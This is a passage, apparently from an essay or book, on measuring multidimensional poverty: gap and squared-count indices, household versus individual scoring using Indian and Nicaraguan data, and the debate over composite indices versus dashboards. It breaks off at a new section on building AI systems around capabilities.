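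These versions need cardinal data, in which the distances between the numbers mean something. Suppose the cutoff is a private latrine, and a household loses the use of a shared latrine and now has no toilet. If we number no toilet, shared latrine, private latrine and flush toilet as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the household's gap rises by 0.33. If we number them 1, 5, 6 and 100, it rises by 0.67. Alkire and Foster (2019), in *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement*, think the need for cardinal data effectively rules out gaps for most studies of multidimensional poverty. They add that even a variable with its own scale, such as income or years of schooling, may have the wrong scale for measuring gains and losses. Ten minutes added to a journey can matter more than thirty, as with the cleaner and the shopkeeper whose town closed a bus route.

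Even when an index measures the size of each gap, the poverty cutoff can still make it fall when a poorer person gives something to a less poor one. In an example of Datt's, two of three people are poor because they are deprived in at least two of four dimensions. The poorer one gives two thirds of what she has in one dimension to the less poor one, who is then no longer deprived in that dimension and no longer counts as poor. With α = 1, the index falls from 0.300 to 0.225, although the poorer woman has become poorer still. If every deprivation counted, the index would rise to 0.308.

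A gap measure also ignores any loss that occurs before a person reaches the deprivation cutoff. The shopkeeper's journey to the clinic went from 10 minutes to 40, but with a cutoff of 60 minutes his loss counts as zero. This is reasonable in a study of poverty, but a study of who is affected needs a scale that covers everyone. The ICECAP-A questionnaire has one, from no capability to full capability, though the differences between its levels are only as reliable as the best-worst survey used to set them.

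### When one more deprivation counts for more

Another group of measures keeps the simple count of deprivations but gives each additional one more weight. The economists Nicole Rippin and Gaurav Datt have both proposed such measures without a poverty cutoff. Alkire and Foster keep the cutoff and raise each poor person's deprivation score to a power γ. Averaging the results gives the share of people who are poor when γ is 0, the MPI when γ is 1, and what they call the squared count when γ is 2.

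Squaring without a cutoff makes household 2's loss the largest of the three in the earlier table. Losing its toilet now counts about two and a half times as much as household 1 losing its water, because household 2 was already deprived in so much else. If we keep the cutoff, household 1's score still jumps when it becomes poor, though by less than under the MPI.

Datt gives deprivations more weight as they accumulate because one more may overwhelm someone who already has many. He cites trials in six countries of a programme that gave very poor households a productive asset along with training, food or cash support and other help. The gains lasted, which fits the idea that several deprivations together trap people in poverty. But the trials didn't test whether each part of the programme was necessary, so they are fairly weak evidence about how much harder the fifth deprivation is to bear than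 the first.

Some deprivations do less harm to people who already have another. A family with a refrigerator and a television loses more when the power goes off than a family with no appliances, although the second family is more deprived. A measure that uses the same exponent for every pair of deprivations can't capture both these cases and those where one deprivation makes another worse.

The squared score counts household 2's loss for more, which we might justify in two ways. We might think the loss is larger because losing a toilet does more damage to people who are already short of food, money and schooling. Or we might think that the damage is the same but that worse-off people have a stronger claim, which is a judgment about priority rather than the size of the loss. Someone who squares the scores for the second reason, and then also gives priority to the worst off when making the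 decision, counts their disadvantage twice. It seems better to estimate the loss first and apply any priority afterwards, where other people can see it.

### What squaring costs

Seth and Alkire (2014), in *Measuring and Decomposing Inequality among the Multidimensionally Poor Using Ordinal Data*, point out that a poverty measure that is sensitive to inequality cannot be broken down by dimension. Alkire and Foster prove that this conflict arises for any measure that treats people symmetrically, as long as deprivations can move between poor people in the way the next example describes.

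Suppose two poor people are assessed on five equally weighted indicators. One is deprived in four of them and the other in two of those four. Now move one deprivation from the first person to the second, in an indicator where only the first was deprived, so that each has three. A measure that is sensitive to inequality must fall, and the sum of the squared scores does fall, from 0.80 to 0.72. But the number of poor people deprived in each indicator hasn't changed, so a measure that added up separate contributions from each indicator would stay the same. Rippin claimed that her measure was both sensitive to inequality and fully decomposable by dimension, but Alkire and Foster reply that it cannot be broken down in that way.

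The same conflict arises when we ask which part of a loss did the most harm. Under the squared score without a cutoff, household 1's two losses add up to 0.062. Losing electricity accounts for 0.028 of this if it happened first and 0.034 if it happened second. Datt would average over all possible orders, a technique called Shapley decomposition. Here, that gives each loss 0.031.

Averaging works less well for other exponents. Alkire and Foster imagine two undernourished people, one of whom is also deprived in both education indicators and the other in all six living-standard indicators. Each has a score of one half, so nutrition ought to account for the same share of poverty for both. Its share is always a third for the first person, but for the second it varies from about a seventh to more than a third, depending on the exponent. Of the exponents they examined, only 1 and 2 give both people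 the same share. Alkire and Foster therefore suggest using the squared count alongside the MPI. UNDP keeps the MPI unchanged and reports the variance of poor people's scores separately. That variance is 0.023 in the four households.

### Losses that cause other losses

The discussion so far has treated each loss separately, but corrosive disadvantages, such as domestic violence, lead to other losses. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007), in *Disadvantage*, also describe the opposite, a fertile functioning, which tends to bring benefits in other areas once a person has secured it. De-Shalit and Wolff (2013), in *On Fertile Functionings*, give drug addiction and homelessness as further examples of corrosive disadvantages, and suggest that having supportive friends is a fertile functioning.

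One interviewee grew up in a London slum in the late 1940s. His family was very poor, but the neighbours helped one another. The government then demolished the slum and offered the residents new housing. The community broke up, and his family ended up homeless and unemployed. An indicator of housing quality might well have shown an improvement on the day they moved.

We could add the expected later losses to the immediate one. If losing electricity counts as a loss of 0.056 for a family, and there is a one-in-four chance that it will lead to a child leaving school, which has a weight of 0.167, the expected loss is 0.056 + 0.042, or about 0.097. But that probability is hard to estimate. Wolff and de-Shalit describe an Israeli study of people who were 70 in 1990. By 2002, 61 percent of those who had felt lonely had died, compared with 29 percent of the others. Loneliness may have shortened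 lives, but people who are already ill also see less of their friends. Researchers also disagree about whether a mother's job helps or harms her children's education. And if a measure already gives additional deprivations more weight because they compound one another, adding the later losses may count the same harm twice.

### Insecurity

People can also lose something when none of their functionings has changed. Wolff and de-Shalit discuss Sen's example of the very poor people who collect wild honey in the forests of southern Bangladesh and West Bengal, where tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. A collector who comes home safely with his honey has fed his family and kept his health, but he is still badly off because he had to risk his life to do it. Wolff and de-Shalit conclude that insecurity is a disadvantage in itself when people have no reasonable way to avoid it. They exclude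 risks that people take for fun or in the hope of a larger gain.

A tenant whose landlord gains the power to evict her at short notice is in a similar position. She still has her home, but she may worry, take a second job in case she has to move, or put off having children. A good survey of functionings would record some of these effects, though not under housing. People also protect one functioning by giving up another. Wolff and de-Shalit cite a report that 24 percent of Israeli families went without things such as medical supplies or continuous electricity to secure their food during an economic crisis in 2002–3.

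One way to measure a possible loss is to multiply it by its probability, so that a 10 percent risk of losing a home counts as a tenth of a home. Wolff and de-Shalit object that we seldom know the probabilities, and that the multiplication hides the difference between a person with a low but secure income and one with a high but insecure income. They leave open whether either is better off. A researcher could avoid the problem by reporting the possible loss and its likelihood separately, along with what people are already giving up because of the risk. This is less convenient than one number, but it distinguishes a tenant at risk of eviction from someone who has already had a smaller loss.

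### How long a loss lasts

Wolff and de-Shalit care about whether people can sustain a functioning over time, which suggests that duration belongs in the measure too. One way to include it is to add up the difference that a decision makes in each year:

loss = Σ (score in year t with the decision − score in year t without it)

The size of a loss is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, not the change from the year before. Sen notes that a marginal change is always counterfactual in this way, whereas a level can be observed. If household 1's power station was going to close anyway, the household loses one year of electricity when the station is closed a year early.

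With the uncensored score, six months without electricity is a loss of 0.028 (half of 0.056) for each member of household 1. Ten years without a toilet is a loss of 0.56 for each member of household 2, twenty times as much. A reversible loss stops adding to the total once someone repairs the damage, while an irreversible one keeps adding to it for as long as the person would otherwise have had what they lost. The sum is accurate only if every year of a deprivation is equally bad, which is often false. Ten weeks without enough food in a single year can kill a person who would have survived one such week in each of ten years.

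The indicators must also count a loss for as long as it lasts. UNDP's child mortality indicator counts only deaths in the past five years. If household 1 had suffered no other losses, its score would fall from 22.2 to 5.6 percent on the fifth anniversary of the child's death, even though the family would still be without the child.

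## Measuring households and measuring individuals

The global MPI gives everyone in a household the same deprivation score, even if only the wife or only the husband goes hungry or never went to school. If a decision harms only the wife, the index shows either the same loss for both spouses or no loss at all.

Two of the index's rules classify a whole household by the circumstances of one member. Everyone in a household counts as deprived in nutrition if one member is undernourished, and no one counts as deprived in years of schooling if one member has six years of it. Klasen and Lahoti (2016), in *How Serious is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality in Multi-dimensional Poverty Indices?*, point out that the first kind of rule overstates how many individuals are deprived and the second understates it, unless the members of each household are alike.

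Suppose a family has a mud floor, cooks with wood and shares a latrine with neighbours, but has no other deprivations in living standards. The husband finished eight years of school. His wife and his 72-year-old mother never went to school. The couple have a one-year-old daughter and have never lost a child. Only the wife is undernourished. To score the four people individually, we can keep the index's weights and count the three deprivations in living standards for everyone, but count only each person's own nutrition and schooling.

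| Member | Nutrition | Years of schooling | Living standards | Individual score | Household score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 0 | 0 | 3/18 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Wife | 3/18 | 3/18 | 3/18 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| His mother | Not measured over 70 | 3/18 | 3/18 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Daughter | 0 | Does not apply | 3/18 | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The household score is just high enough for all four to count as poor, including the husband, who is deprived only in the things they all share. Scored individually, only the two women are poor, and the wife's score is three times her husband's. If she gets enough to eat, the household score falls to 16.7 percent and nobody in the family counts as poor, although her own score is still 33.3 percent.

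If the husband moves out instead, the household score of the three who remain rises from 33.3 to 50 percent, because none of them has six years of schooling. Their own education has not changed, but they have lost the only person who could read a prescription or a letter from the school.

### What people in a household share

The economists Kaushik Basu and James Foster argued in 1998 that one literate person benefits everyone at home, which is the main justification for the schooling rule. Vijaya, Lahoti and Swaminathan (2013), in *Moving from the Household to the Individual*, reply that household members may not have equal access to that person. They add that a wife who cannot read may have less bargaining power if her husband can read than if he cannot. The benefit of schooling is therefore partly shared, but most of it goes to the person who has the schooling. Food is not shared in this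 way, because two people cannot eat the same portion.

Electricity and a solid floor are much easier to treat as shared, since it would be hard to light a room for only one member of a family. Vijaya and colleagues give everyone in a home the same result on every living-standards indicator.

Some goods look shared only because the survey records whether a household has them, not who works for them or controls them. When a household has no tap, usually only some of its members spend the day carrying water. Klasen and Lahoti therefore moved half the weight of the water and cooking indicators to the people who do the work. In their Indian data, 39 percent of women aged 19 to 50 did most of the cooking on an unsafe stove, and almost no men did.

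Property is similar. In the survey that Vijaya and colleagues used, only 14 percent of the women lived in a household that owned neither its home nor any farmland. But 84 percent of the women personally owned neither, even jointly, compared with 56 percent of the men. A woman whose name is on a deed may still be unable to sell the land or decide how to use it, so these figures may understate the difference in control. The survey could not identify individual owners of smaller things, such as televisions and bicycles, because most families said these belonged to everyone.

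### Men and women in Karnataka

Vijaya and colleagues used a 2010 survey of Karnataka, a state in southwest India, to score deprivation among 11,092 adults in 3,400 households. They gave equal weight to education, living standards, productive assets (a home or farmland) and empowerment. They measured empowerment by whether women could travel alone to places such as the market and could decide to get health care for themselves. They counted anyone with a score of at least 30 percent as poor.

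| | Women who are poor | Men who are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Household score given to each adult | 22% | 21% |
| Individual score | 68% | 30% |
| Individual score without empowerment | 65% | 47% |

About 65 percent of the people who were individually poor lived in households that were not poor. A programme that chose whom to help by household score would miss them.

The size of the gender gap depends partly on the assumption that no man was deprived in empowerment. The researchers made this assumption because interviewers asked only women about restrictions on travel, which field tests had suggested weren't relevant to men. Without the empowerment dimension, the gap falls from 39 points to 18, which is still large.

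The overall poverty rates are harder to interpret than the gap. An adult who had not finished primary school and had no home or land in their own name scored 37.5 percent, which counted as poor even if their household was comfortable. A young man who lives on his father's farm and expects to inherit it is deprived in individual ownership, but it seems odd to say that he lacks much.

### Men, women and children across India

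Klasen and Lahoti extended individual scoring to children, using a 2012 survey of 42,152 Indian households and the same three dimensions as the global MPI. The results by age group in their 2016 version show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Group | Poor by household score | Poor by individual score |
|---|---|---|
| Boys under 7 | 46% | 54% |
| Girls under 7 | 48% | 56% |
| Boys 7–18 | 42% | 29% |
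| Girls 7–18 | 43% | 29% |
| Men 19–50 | 33% | 33% |
| Women 19–50 | 35% | 48% |
| Men over 50 | 38% | 54% |
| Women over 50 | 40% | 78% |

The published version, *How Serious is the Neglect of Intra‐Household Inequality in Multidimensional Poverty* (Klasen and Lahoti, 2021), reports that the poverty rate is 14 percentage points higher for women than for men by the individual measure, but almost the same for both by the household measure. (The tables in the 2016 version give a gap of 12 points.) The household measure misclassified 22 percent of males and 27 percent of females. Among all females, 19 percent were poor but classified as not poor, and 8 percent were not poor but classified as poor. These two errors were equally common among males.

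Differences between people in the same home made up 30 percent of inequality in deprivation scores. In 1990, the economists Lawrence Haddad and Ravi Kanbur found a similar share in the Philippines, where 30 to 40 percent of inequality in calorie intake was within households.

Almost all of the gender gap in India comes from schooling. Under the household rule, 10 percent of people are deprived in schooling, but 36 percent lack enough schooling themselves. Among women over 50, 77 percent lack enough. Undernourishment is about equally common among men and women, at a little over 20 percent.

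Schooling also has a large effect on the individual measure. It is the only education indicator, so it has a third of the total weight. The poverty cutoff is also a third, so anyone who falls short in schooling counts as poor, whatever else they have. Among older women, 77 percent had less than five years of school, so the finding that 78 percent of them are poor adds very little. When Klasen and Lahoti cut education's weight to a quarter, the gender gap shrank from 12 points to 8 or 9, so the gap doesn't depend entirely on this weighting. Boys and girls aged 7 to 18 were equally likely to be behind in school, which suggests that the gap will narrow as they grow up.

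### Women's schooling in the global index

The surveys behind the global MPI record each person's schooling, so researchers can check how often the household rule hides a difference between men and women. *Unmasking disparities by ethnicity, caste and gender*, which UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI) published with the 2021 index, found that nearly two thirds of the world's 1.3 billion poor people lived in households where no woman or girl had completed six years of school.

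In most of these households, no man or boy had completed six years of schooling either. But according to OPHI's *Two-thirds of the world’s poor have no educated females at home* (2021), 215 million poor people lived in homes where at least one man or boy had that much schooling and no woman or girl did. The index counts everyone in those homes as not deprived in years of schooling.

These 215 million people are poor because of other deprivations, so the rule lowers their scores but doesn't remove them from the count. If the index required a woman or girl with six years of schooling, their scores would each rise by 16.7 points, and the average score of the 1.3 billion would rise by nearly 3 points. Some households now just below the poverty cutoff would also be counted as poor.

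Researchers without individual data have often compared households headed by women with those headed by men. In Karnataka, 23 percent of households headed by women and 25 percent of those headed by men were poor by the household measure. Researchers can't tell from this comparison how women in general are doing, because most women live in households headed by men.

### Where the gender gap is small

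Individual measures don't always show that women are poorer than men. In *Gender and Multidimensional Poverty in Nicaragua*, Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen (2018) used a 2014 survey to score 29,381 people on education, health and living standards. They found that 56.5 percent of females and 58.9 percent of males were poor. Adult women had more schooling than men but reported more chronic illness.

When Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen added a fourth dimension, which covered employment for adults under 60 and access to any income for older people, women became clearly more likely to be poor. An adult was deprived in employment if, for example, she was not looking for a job because she did unpaid work at home. This includes women who have no money of their own, but also some who could have worked and chose to stay at home with their children. The data did not cover violence or how people spend their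 time, and either might have widened the gap further.

*Gender and multidimensional poverty in Tunisia*, by Brini and Chaouech, found an overall gender gap of less than 11 percent, with women worse off, especially among old people. The Individual Deprivation Measure, the forerunner of the Equality Insights programme, is based on interviews with adults about their own lives instead of existing household data. In 2015, Sharon Bessell reported that its results from the Philippines showed rather little inequality between men and women.

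Scoring individuals instead of households can raise or lower the measured poverty rate. It raised the rate in India from 38 to 44 percent, but Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen cite a study of Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru in which the household measure gave higher rates in all four countries.

### Why most measures still use households

The main reason is that the surveys UNDP relies on were not designed to score individuals. UNDP explains that one of its two main survey programmes weighs and measures only young children. The other usually also measures women aged 15 to 49, but includes men in only a few countries. In most countries, then, a husband's hunger doesn't appear in the household score, and a researcher couldn't score his nutrition individually either.

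Even the Indian survey had body measurements for only 60 percent of adults. Klasen and Lahoti filled most of the gaps by assuming that the others were like the adults of the same sex in their household, so their individual measure is partly a household measure. Surveys designed to measure individuals, such as Bessell's, avoid this problem, but Klasen and Lahoti note that such surveys tend to have small samples and would be expensive to repeat on a large scale.

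A household score is also easy to use across a whole population, since everyone gets one, including babies and people who were out when the interviewer called. For living standards, it may be nearly as accurate as an individual score. It is a natural choice for a government deciding which homes to connect to the electricity grid, but much less suitable for deciding who should get extra food or adult literacy classes.

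*Analyzing Individual Disadvantages alongside Household Poverty to Illuminate Gendered and Intrahousehold Disparities* (Alkire and Ul Haq, 2025) suggests keeping the household index and analysing individual data beside it. Researchers could count, for example, how many out-of-school girls live in households that are not poor, and how many have a brother who attends school. Alkire and Ul Haq tried this in seven South Asian countries and found significant differences between boys and girls in school attendance. They also looked at "pioneer children", the first in their families to complete six years of school. Under the household rule, grandparents who never learned to read no longer count as deprived in schooling once a child does this.

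This approach needs no new surveys, and it can find people whom a household index misses. Alkire and Ul Haq cite research showing that about half of the undernourished women and children in Africa live outside the poorest 40 percent of households, ranked by their assets. But because the approach examines one disadvantage at a time, it doesn't show which member of a family is the most deprived overall.

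### Comparing a baby with her grandmother

Some indicators don't apply at every age, which is a problem for an overall individual score but not for a household score. A one-year-old cannot have completed six years of school, and a woman of 72 cannot be missing from primary school. We can either use the same indicators for everyone, including people they don't apply to, or use different indicators and accept that the same score can mean different things.

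Whether the baby in the family of four counts as poor depends on the solution chosen. In the table, her score is 16.7 percent because we counted no deprivation in education. Klasen and Lahoti instead treat a child under 7 as deprived if at least half of the household members aged 12 or over lack five years of schooling. Two of the three adults in her family lack that much schooling, so under this rule her score rises to 33.3 percent and she counts as poor.

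With the rule, 54 percent of boys and 56 percent of girls under 7 in India were counted as poor. When Klasen and Lahoti instead assumed that young children were not deprived in education, the figures fell to 18 and 19 percent, and young children went from being one of the poorest age groups to being the least poor. The rule makes some sense as a guess about a child's prospects, but many children of uneducated parents now finish primary school, and the rule doesn't measure how a child is living today.

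Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen chose separate indicators for four age groups. A child under 6 was deprived in education if she did not attend nursery or any other school and the head of her household had less than nine years of schooling. An adult was deprived if he had less than nine years of schooling. About 56 percent of both groups were deprived, but it is hard to say that a toddler at home with her mother and a man who left school at 12 are equally deprived. The health indicators also differed, since diarrhoea in the past month counted for a child but not for an adult.

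One way to avoid such comparisons is to compare children only with other children. Alkire and Ul Haq list many measures that do this, including one for everyone under 18, published in 2010 by UNICEF and the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America. These measures can include things that matter only in childhood, and can reveal differences between a brother and a sister. They can't show whether the sister or her grandmother is worse off, and a measure that covers all ages up to 17 still has to compare babies with teenagers.

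The household measure compares people of all ages easily only because it doesn't take age into account. UNDP reported in October 2026 that 617 million children were poor, meaning they lived in poor households. The figure doesn't show whether their parents fed them before or after the rest of the household.

### Who ranks as worst off

In the Indian data, the household measure ranks children aged 7 to 18 as poorer than people over 50, but the individual measure ranks the older group as poorer by a wide margin. In Nicaragua, more than nine in ten people aged 60 or over were poor by the individual measure, making them the poorest age group. But official figures based on money suggest that adults and old people have the lowest poverty rates there.

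Old people rank so low on these measures mainly because few of them went to school for long. That is a real deprivation, and it can still make dealing with a bank or a hospital harder. But most of it happened fifty years ago, so a ranking meant to show who most needs help now might reasonably give schooling less weight for a retired person than for a 20-year-old looking for work.

Switching from household to individual scores changes the ranking of places much less than the ranking of people. Klasen and Lahoti ranked India's states by both measures and found a correlation above 0.97, so a government could use household scores to decide which states need the most money. Within a family, everyone has the same household score, but the undernourished wife is worse off than her husband by the individual score. That comparison is fairly secure, because the same indicators apply to both of them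 and she is at least as deprived as he is in every one. The comparison between her mother-in-law and the baby depends on how infants are scored. The mother-in-law ranks above the baby under one rule and level with the baby under another.

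## One composite index or a dashboard of indicators

A government can publish its indicators separately, as a dashboard, if it doesn't want to choose weights or decide how to compare a baby's deprivation with her grandmother's. A dashboard avoids many of the problems described in the previous sections, but it doesn't show how deprivations combine in people's lives.

Suppose two villages, Alder and Birch, have four inhabitants each, and a researcher checks everyone for four deprivations. In Alder, each person has one deprivation, and no two people have the same one. In Birch, one woman has all four and her three neighbours have none.

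| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Undernourished | 25% | 25% |
| Unable to read | 25% | 25% |
| Without safe water | 25% | 25% |
| Badly housed | 25% | 25% |
| Index, if two deprivations make a person poor | 0 | 0.25 |
| Index, if one deprivation makes a person poor | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, each deprivation adds 0.25 to a person's score. If the poverty cutoff is two deprivations, nobody in Alder is poor and its index is 0. In Birch, a quarter of the people are poor and their average score is 1, so the index is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. A dashboard of the four indicators would show the same figures for both villages.

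The index differs between Alder and Birch only because of the poverty cutoff. If one deprivation is enough to make a person poor, the index is just the weighted average of the four indicators. Everyone in Alder is then poor with a score of 0.25, and the index is 0.25 in both villages. We could still tell the villages apart by the share of people who are poor, which is 100 percent in Alder and 25 percent in Birch. It is also debatable whether an index of 0 describes Alder well, since everybody there lacks something important. The dashboard at least shows that some people in Alder are deprived.

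Decancq and Lugo think that examining indicators one at a time can be a valid method for a planner who wants to know how policy is doing in each area and doesn't need a single ranking. But it is a poor way to find out how citizens are doing, because a planner who used it would be indifferent between a society where the same people have all the wealth and health and one where the rich are ill and the poor are well.

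### Ravallion's objections to a single index

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion 2011) calls a composite index a "mashup" if its designers can choose the components and weights more or less as they like, limited only by the available data. National income is a composite too, but economic theory gives some reason to weight goods by their market prices. Ravallion thinks nothing comparable supports the weights in the Human Development Index or the global MPI.

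He doubts that one set of weights could suit every country, let alone every household. A nearby school, for example, must matter more to a household with children than to one without.

The weights also imply trade-offs that few users see. Ravallion calculated that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to match the 2010 Human Development Index of the next-lowest country. In *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, a guest post on Oxfam's blog, he made the same complaint about the MPI, which equates a child's death with a few deprivations in living standards.

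His other main objection is that policymakers need the components, and better weights would not answer it. He describes a government that can give each area either cash transfers or better services. To put numbers on his example, suppose two districts have 100 households each, and income and services have equal weight.

| District | Households short of income | Households short of services | Index |
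|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 20 | 0.40 |
| South | 20 | 60 | 0.40 |

If the government sends cash to the north and services to the south, it can end 120 of the 160 deprivations, but the reverse will end only 40. The index is the same in both districts, so it doesn't show which allocation is better. Ravallion grants that the MPI is easy to break down into its components, but wonders what purpose adding them up served.

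A single ranking can also distort what governments do. A cabinet minister in a developing country told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to quickly do something about the country's low position in the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company. The minister identified the key indicators and passed a few fairly simple laws. The ranking improved markedly, but he readily admitted that the changes were unlikely to do much for the country's development. Ministers can also target the easiest items on a dashboard, but a single rank makes this more tempting because progress on any component can improve it.

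The index's supporters replied that politicians and journalists understand a single ranking, and that this creates pressure for reform. The project's website credited the index with inspiring or influencing 26 reforms. Ravallion thought such influence would be hard to establish. He suspected that countries learn more from each other's policies, such as Mexico's conditional cash transfer programme, which many other governments adapted, than from their composite rankings.

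In *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, Ravallion argues for a credible set of several indices instead of one. He does not want to abolish composite indices, and he credits the Human Development Index with drawing attention to parts of life that money doesn't capture well. Some indicators within the set would still have to be combined, and he would ideally take the weights from the choices that well-informed poor people make.

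### Who is poor?

The MPI's designers, Alkire, Foster and Santos (2011), replied in *Where did identification go?* that Ravallion had skipped the step of identifying who is poor, which must come before measuring poverty. They argue that this step requires data on all the deprivations of the same people.

In the northern district, for example, 60 households are short of income and 20 are short of services. Between 0 and 20 households could be short of both, and between 60 and 80 could be short of at least one. Measuring each shortage more accurately wouldn't narrow these ranges, because that requires asking the same households about both.

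Alkire (2011), in *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, accepts that an index isn't useful just because it can be constructed, but argues that a rigorous one adds value by conveying information that separate indicators leave out. That information matters whenever the right response depends on which deprivations a household faces together. A household that lacks only a clinic needs a clinic, but one that is also short of money may need help with bus fare to reach one. Separate figures are enough for the choice in Ravallion's example, between cash and services for a whole district.

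The World Bank's *Multidimensional poverty analysis* explains that with a dashboard, researchers can use the best available source for each dimension. An index like the MPI needs one survey that covers every dimension. The World Bank's multidimensional measure has to leave out China, and its surveys cover only 35 percent of people in East Asia and the Pacific. Lara Ibarra and colleagues note that China does have an estimate of monetary poverty, which a dashboard could include.

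Alkire, Foster and Santos seem to be right that we need joint data to find out who is poor in several ways at once. But such data don't justify any particular weights, and on this point Ravallion's criticism still holds. Even when a survey shows exactly which deprivations each person has, changing the weights can change who counts as poor, so somebody still has to choose the weights and defend them.

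### Reporting overlaps without adding them up

Publishing joint data doesn't require combining them into one number. In *Multidimensional Poverty Analysis*, Ferreira and Lugo (2012) call the choice between an index and a dashboard a false dichotomy and offer three alternatives.

The simplest option is a dashboard with a Venn diagram. The economist Anthony Atkinson and his co-authors drew one for the European Union, with circles for people at risk of poverty, people who were materially deprived, and people under 60 in households where nobody worked. The overlaps show how many people have two or three of these problems. The circles would coincide in Birch but would not touch in Alder. Drawing the diagram doesn't require deciding how bad joblessness is compared with poverty.

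A Venn diagram works well for three problems, because three circles create only seven regions. The MPI's ten indicators can combine in 1,023 ways. A researcher could make the diagram readable by grouping them into health, education and living standards, but she would have to decide how many missing items make a household deprived in living standards, a choice of the kind the diagram was meant to avoid.

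Dominance tests extend the principle of dominance from two people to two populations. They can compare the share of each population that falls below both a given income and a given length of life. If one population's share is at least as high at every pair of levels, Ferreira and Lugo conclude that it is poorer wherever we draw the poverty line and however we weight the dimensions. Birch does worse than Alder on such a test because each deprivation is equally common in both villages, but having any two together is more common in Birch.

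This result still depends on the assumption that deprivations do at least as much harm together as apart. Someone who considered anyone with at least one deprivation poor, and only counted the poor, would find four in Alder and one in Birch. Dominance tests also leave many populations unranked, as they do many individuals. Decancq and Lugo observe that analysts and policymakers often prefer a complete ranking.

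Ferreira and Lugo's third suggestion is to add a copula to the dashboard, a function that describes how closely people's positions in different dimensions are related, such as how often those in the poorest tenth are also in the least healthy tenth. They recommend it mainly for studying the wellbeing of a whole population, including people who are not deprived.

Another compromise is to keep the index and publish everything that went into it. The World Bank does this with its multidimensional measure, by which 16.7 percent of people are poor. Lara Ibarra and colleagues also give the share of people deprived in each indicator and a diagram of the overlaps, which provide information that the 16.7 percent figure alone does not. Inadequate sanitation is the most common deprivation, affecting 23.8 percent of people, so at least 7.1 percent of people must lack adequate sanitation without counting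 as poor. About a quarter of the poor are deprived in all three dimensions.

Ravallion would also let readers change the weights on an index's website and see how the ranking changes. He praises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for allowing this with its Better Life Index. This answers most of his complaints about hidden choices. But most people will probably read only the headline number, so the default weights still have to be defensible.

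### What official commissions recommended

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report recommended that surveys record how different parts of each person's life are linked, and that statistical offices provide the information people need to construct various indices of the quality of life. It did not endorse a single index. For environmental sustainability, it recommended a dashboard of indicators.

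The commission thought an index could be useful for describing one person's life. In a passage Alkire quotes, it called a person's wellbeing "a summary index of the person's functionings".

Atkinson later chaired a commission on global poverty for the World Bank. Its report, *Monitoring Global Poverty* (2017), recommended publishing complementary indicators alongside the monetary poverty rate. These were to cover the overlap between deprivations and include an index based on counting them. The World Bank now publishes such an index, though it includes monetary poverty as one of the deprivations.

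The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP published the most recent proposal, *Counting What Counts*, in May 2026. Member states had asked for a limited set of indicators that every country could use to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of economic output. According to the UN, the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators covering the economy, the environment, society and wellbeing, many of them taken from the Sustainable Development Goals. The UN also reports that member states held informal talks in June on the scope of the negotiations to follow.

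In *How should we measure progress in the 21st century?*, Alkire (2026) discusses why the UN framework could reshape how the world measures progress. A designer of the MPI can take a dashboard seriously without contradiction. The same person can be hungry, illiterate and badly housed, so a poverty measure that treats these separately misses how they overlap. But many indicators of a country's progress don't describe individuals. If a country's forests are shrinking, it makes little sense to ask which citizens have that problem together with illiteracy. For indicators that do describe individuals, two countries could still have identical dashboards and differ as much as Alder and Birch, unless the dashboards also showed how deprivations overlap.

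A dashboard doesn't entirely avoid weights either. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes 59 measures of national wellbeing every year but only seven headline measures every quarter, according to its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). The other 52 have no weight in the quarterly headlines. If the office published all 59 every quarter, journalists would choose among them and be less likely than the office to explain their choice.

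### Monitoring a country and putting one person first

A statistics office that monitors a country doesn't have to weigh hunger against illiteracy. If hunger falls while illiteracy rises, the office can publish both facts, and the health and education ministries can each act on the one that concerns them, without anyone having to decide whether the country is better off overall.

Anyone who uses indicators to divide a budget has to decide how to weight them, and that decision can substantially change the allocations. Ravallion examined how the World Bank allocated cheap loans among 77 poor countries, using an index of policy quality that gave most of its weight to governance. The index had a correlation of 0.96 with a version that weighted four policy areas equally, which would normally reassure someone who only wanted to monitor the countries. But he estimated that the heavier weight on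 governance raised the loans of 16 countries by at least 20 percent and cut those of 15 others by at least 20 percent.

The effect was so large because a 1 percent rise in a country's index raised its loans per person by about 5 percent. At that rate, a country whose index is 4 percent higher gets about 22 percent more per person. Small differences in weights can therefore matter a great deal to the people who depend on the loans, even if they barely change a published table.

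When two people are considered for one place on a programme, even a tiny difference can decide who gets it. In the earlier example, Maya scores 40 for nourishment and 90 for reading, while Omar scores 90 for nourishment and 40 for reading. An official doesn't need an index to give the place to Maya if it offers only free meals, or to Omar if it offers only reading lessons. This applies Ravallion's advice about cash and services to individuals, and it will settle many real cases because most programmes offer one kind of help.

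Suppose instead that the place is at a boarding school, which would feed and teach either child, and that the official wants to help the child who is worse off overall. A dashboard would show that Maya is hungrier and Omar reads less well, which the official already knows. If she chooses Maya because she thinks Maya is worse off, she is giving nourishment more than half the weight, even if she never writes the weight down. She could draw lots, which seems fair if reasonable people disagree about the weights. But if she thinks hunger matters more than reading, a lottery may give the place to the child with the weaker claim.

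The official has one advantage over the designer of a global index. She needs to compare only two children, so she can find out about their circumstances and what they and their parents care about, instead of applying the same weights to everyone. But she may treat similar children differently from one week to the next, and a rejected family may not know why. If she has many of these decisions, it would be better to publish a rough set of weights in advance and explain any exceptions.

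## Proposals to build AI systems around people's capabilities

An official who had to make thousands of choices between children like Maya and Omar might want an AI system's help. Most existing systems would be an awkward starting point because developers usually train them on what people prefer, not what people are able to do.

### Training on preferences

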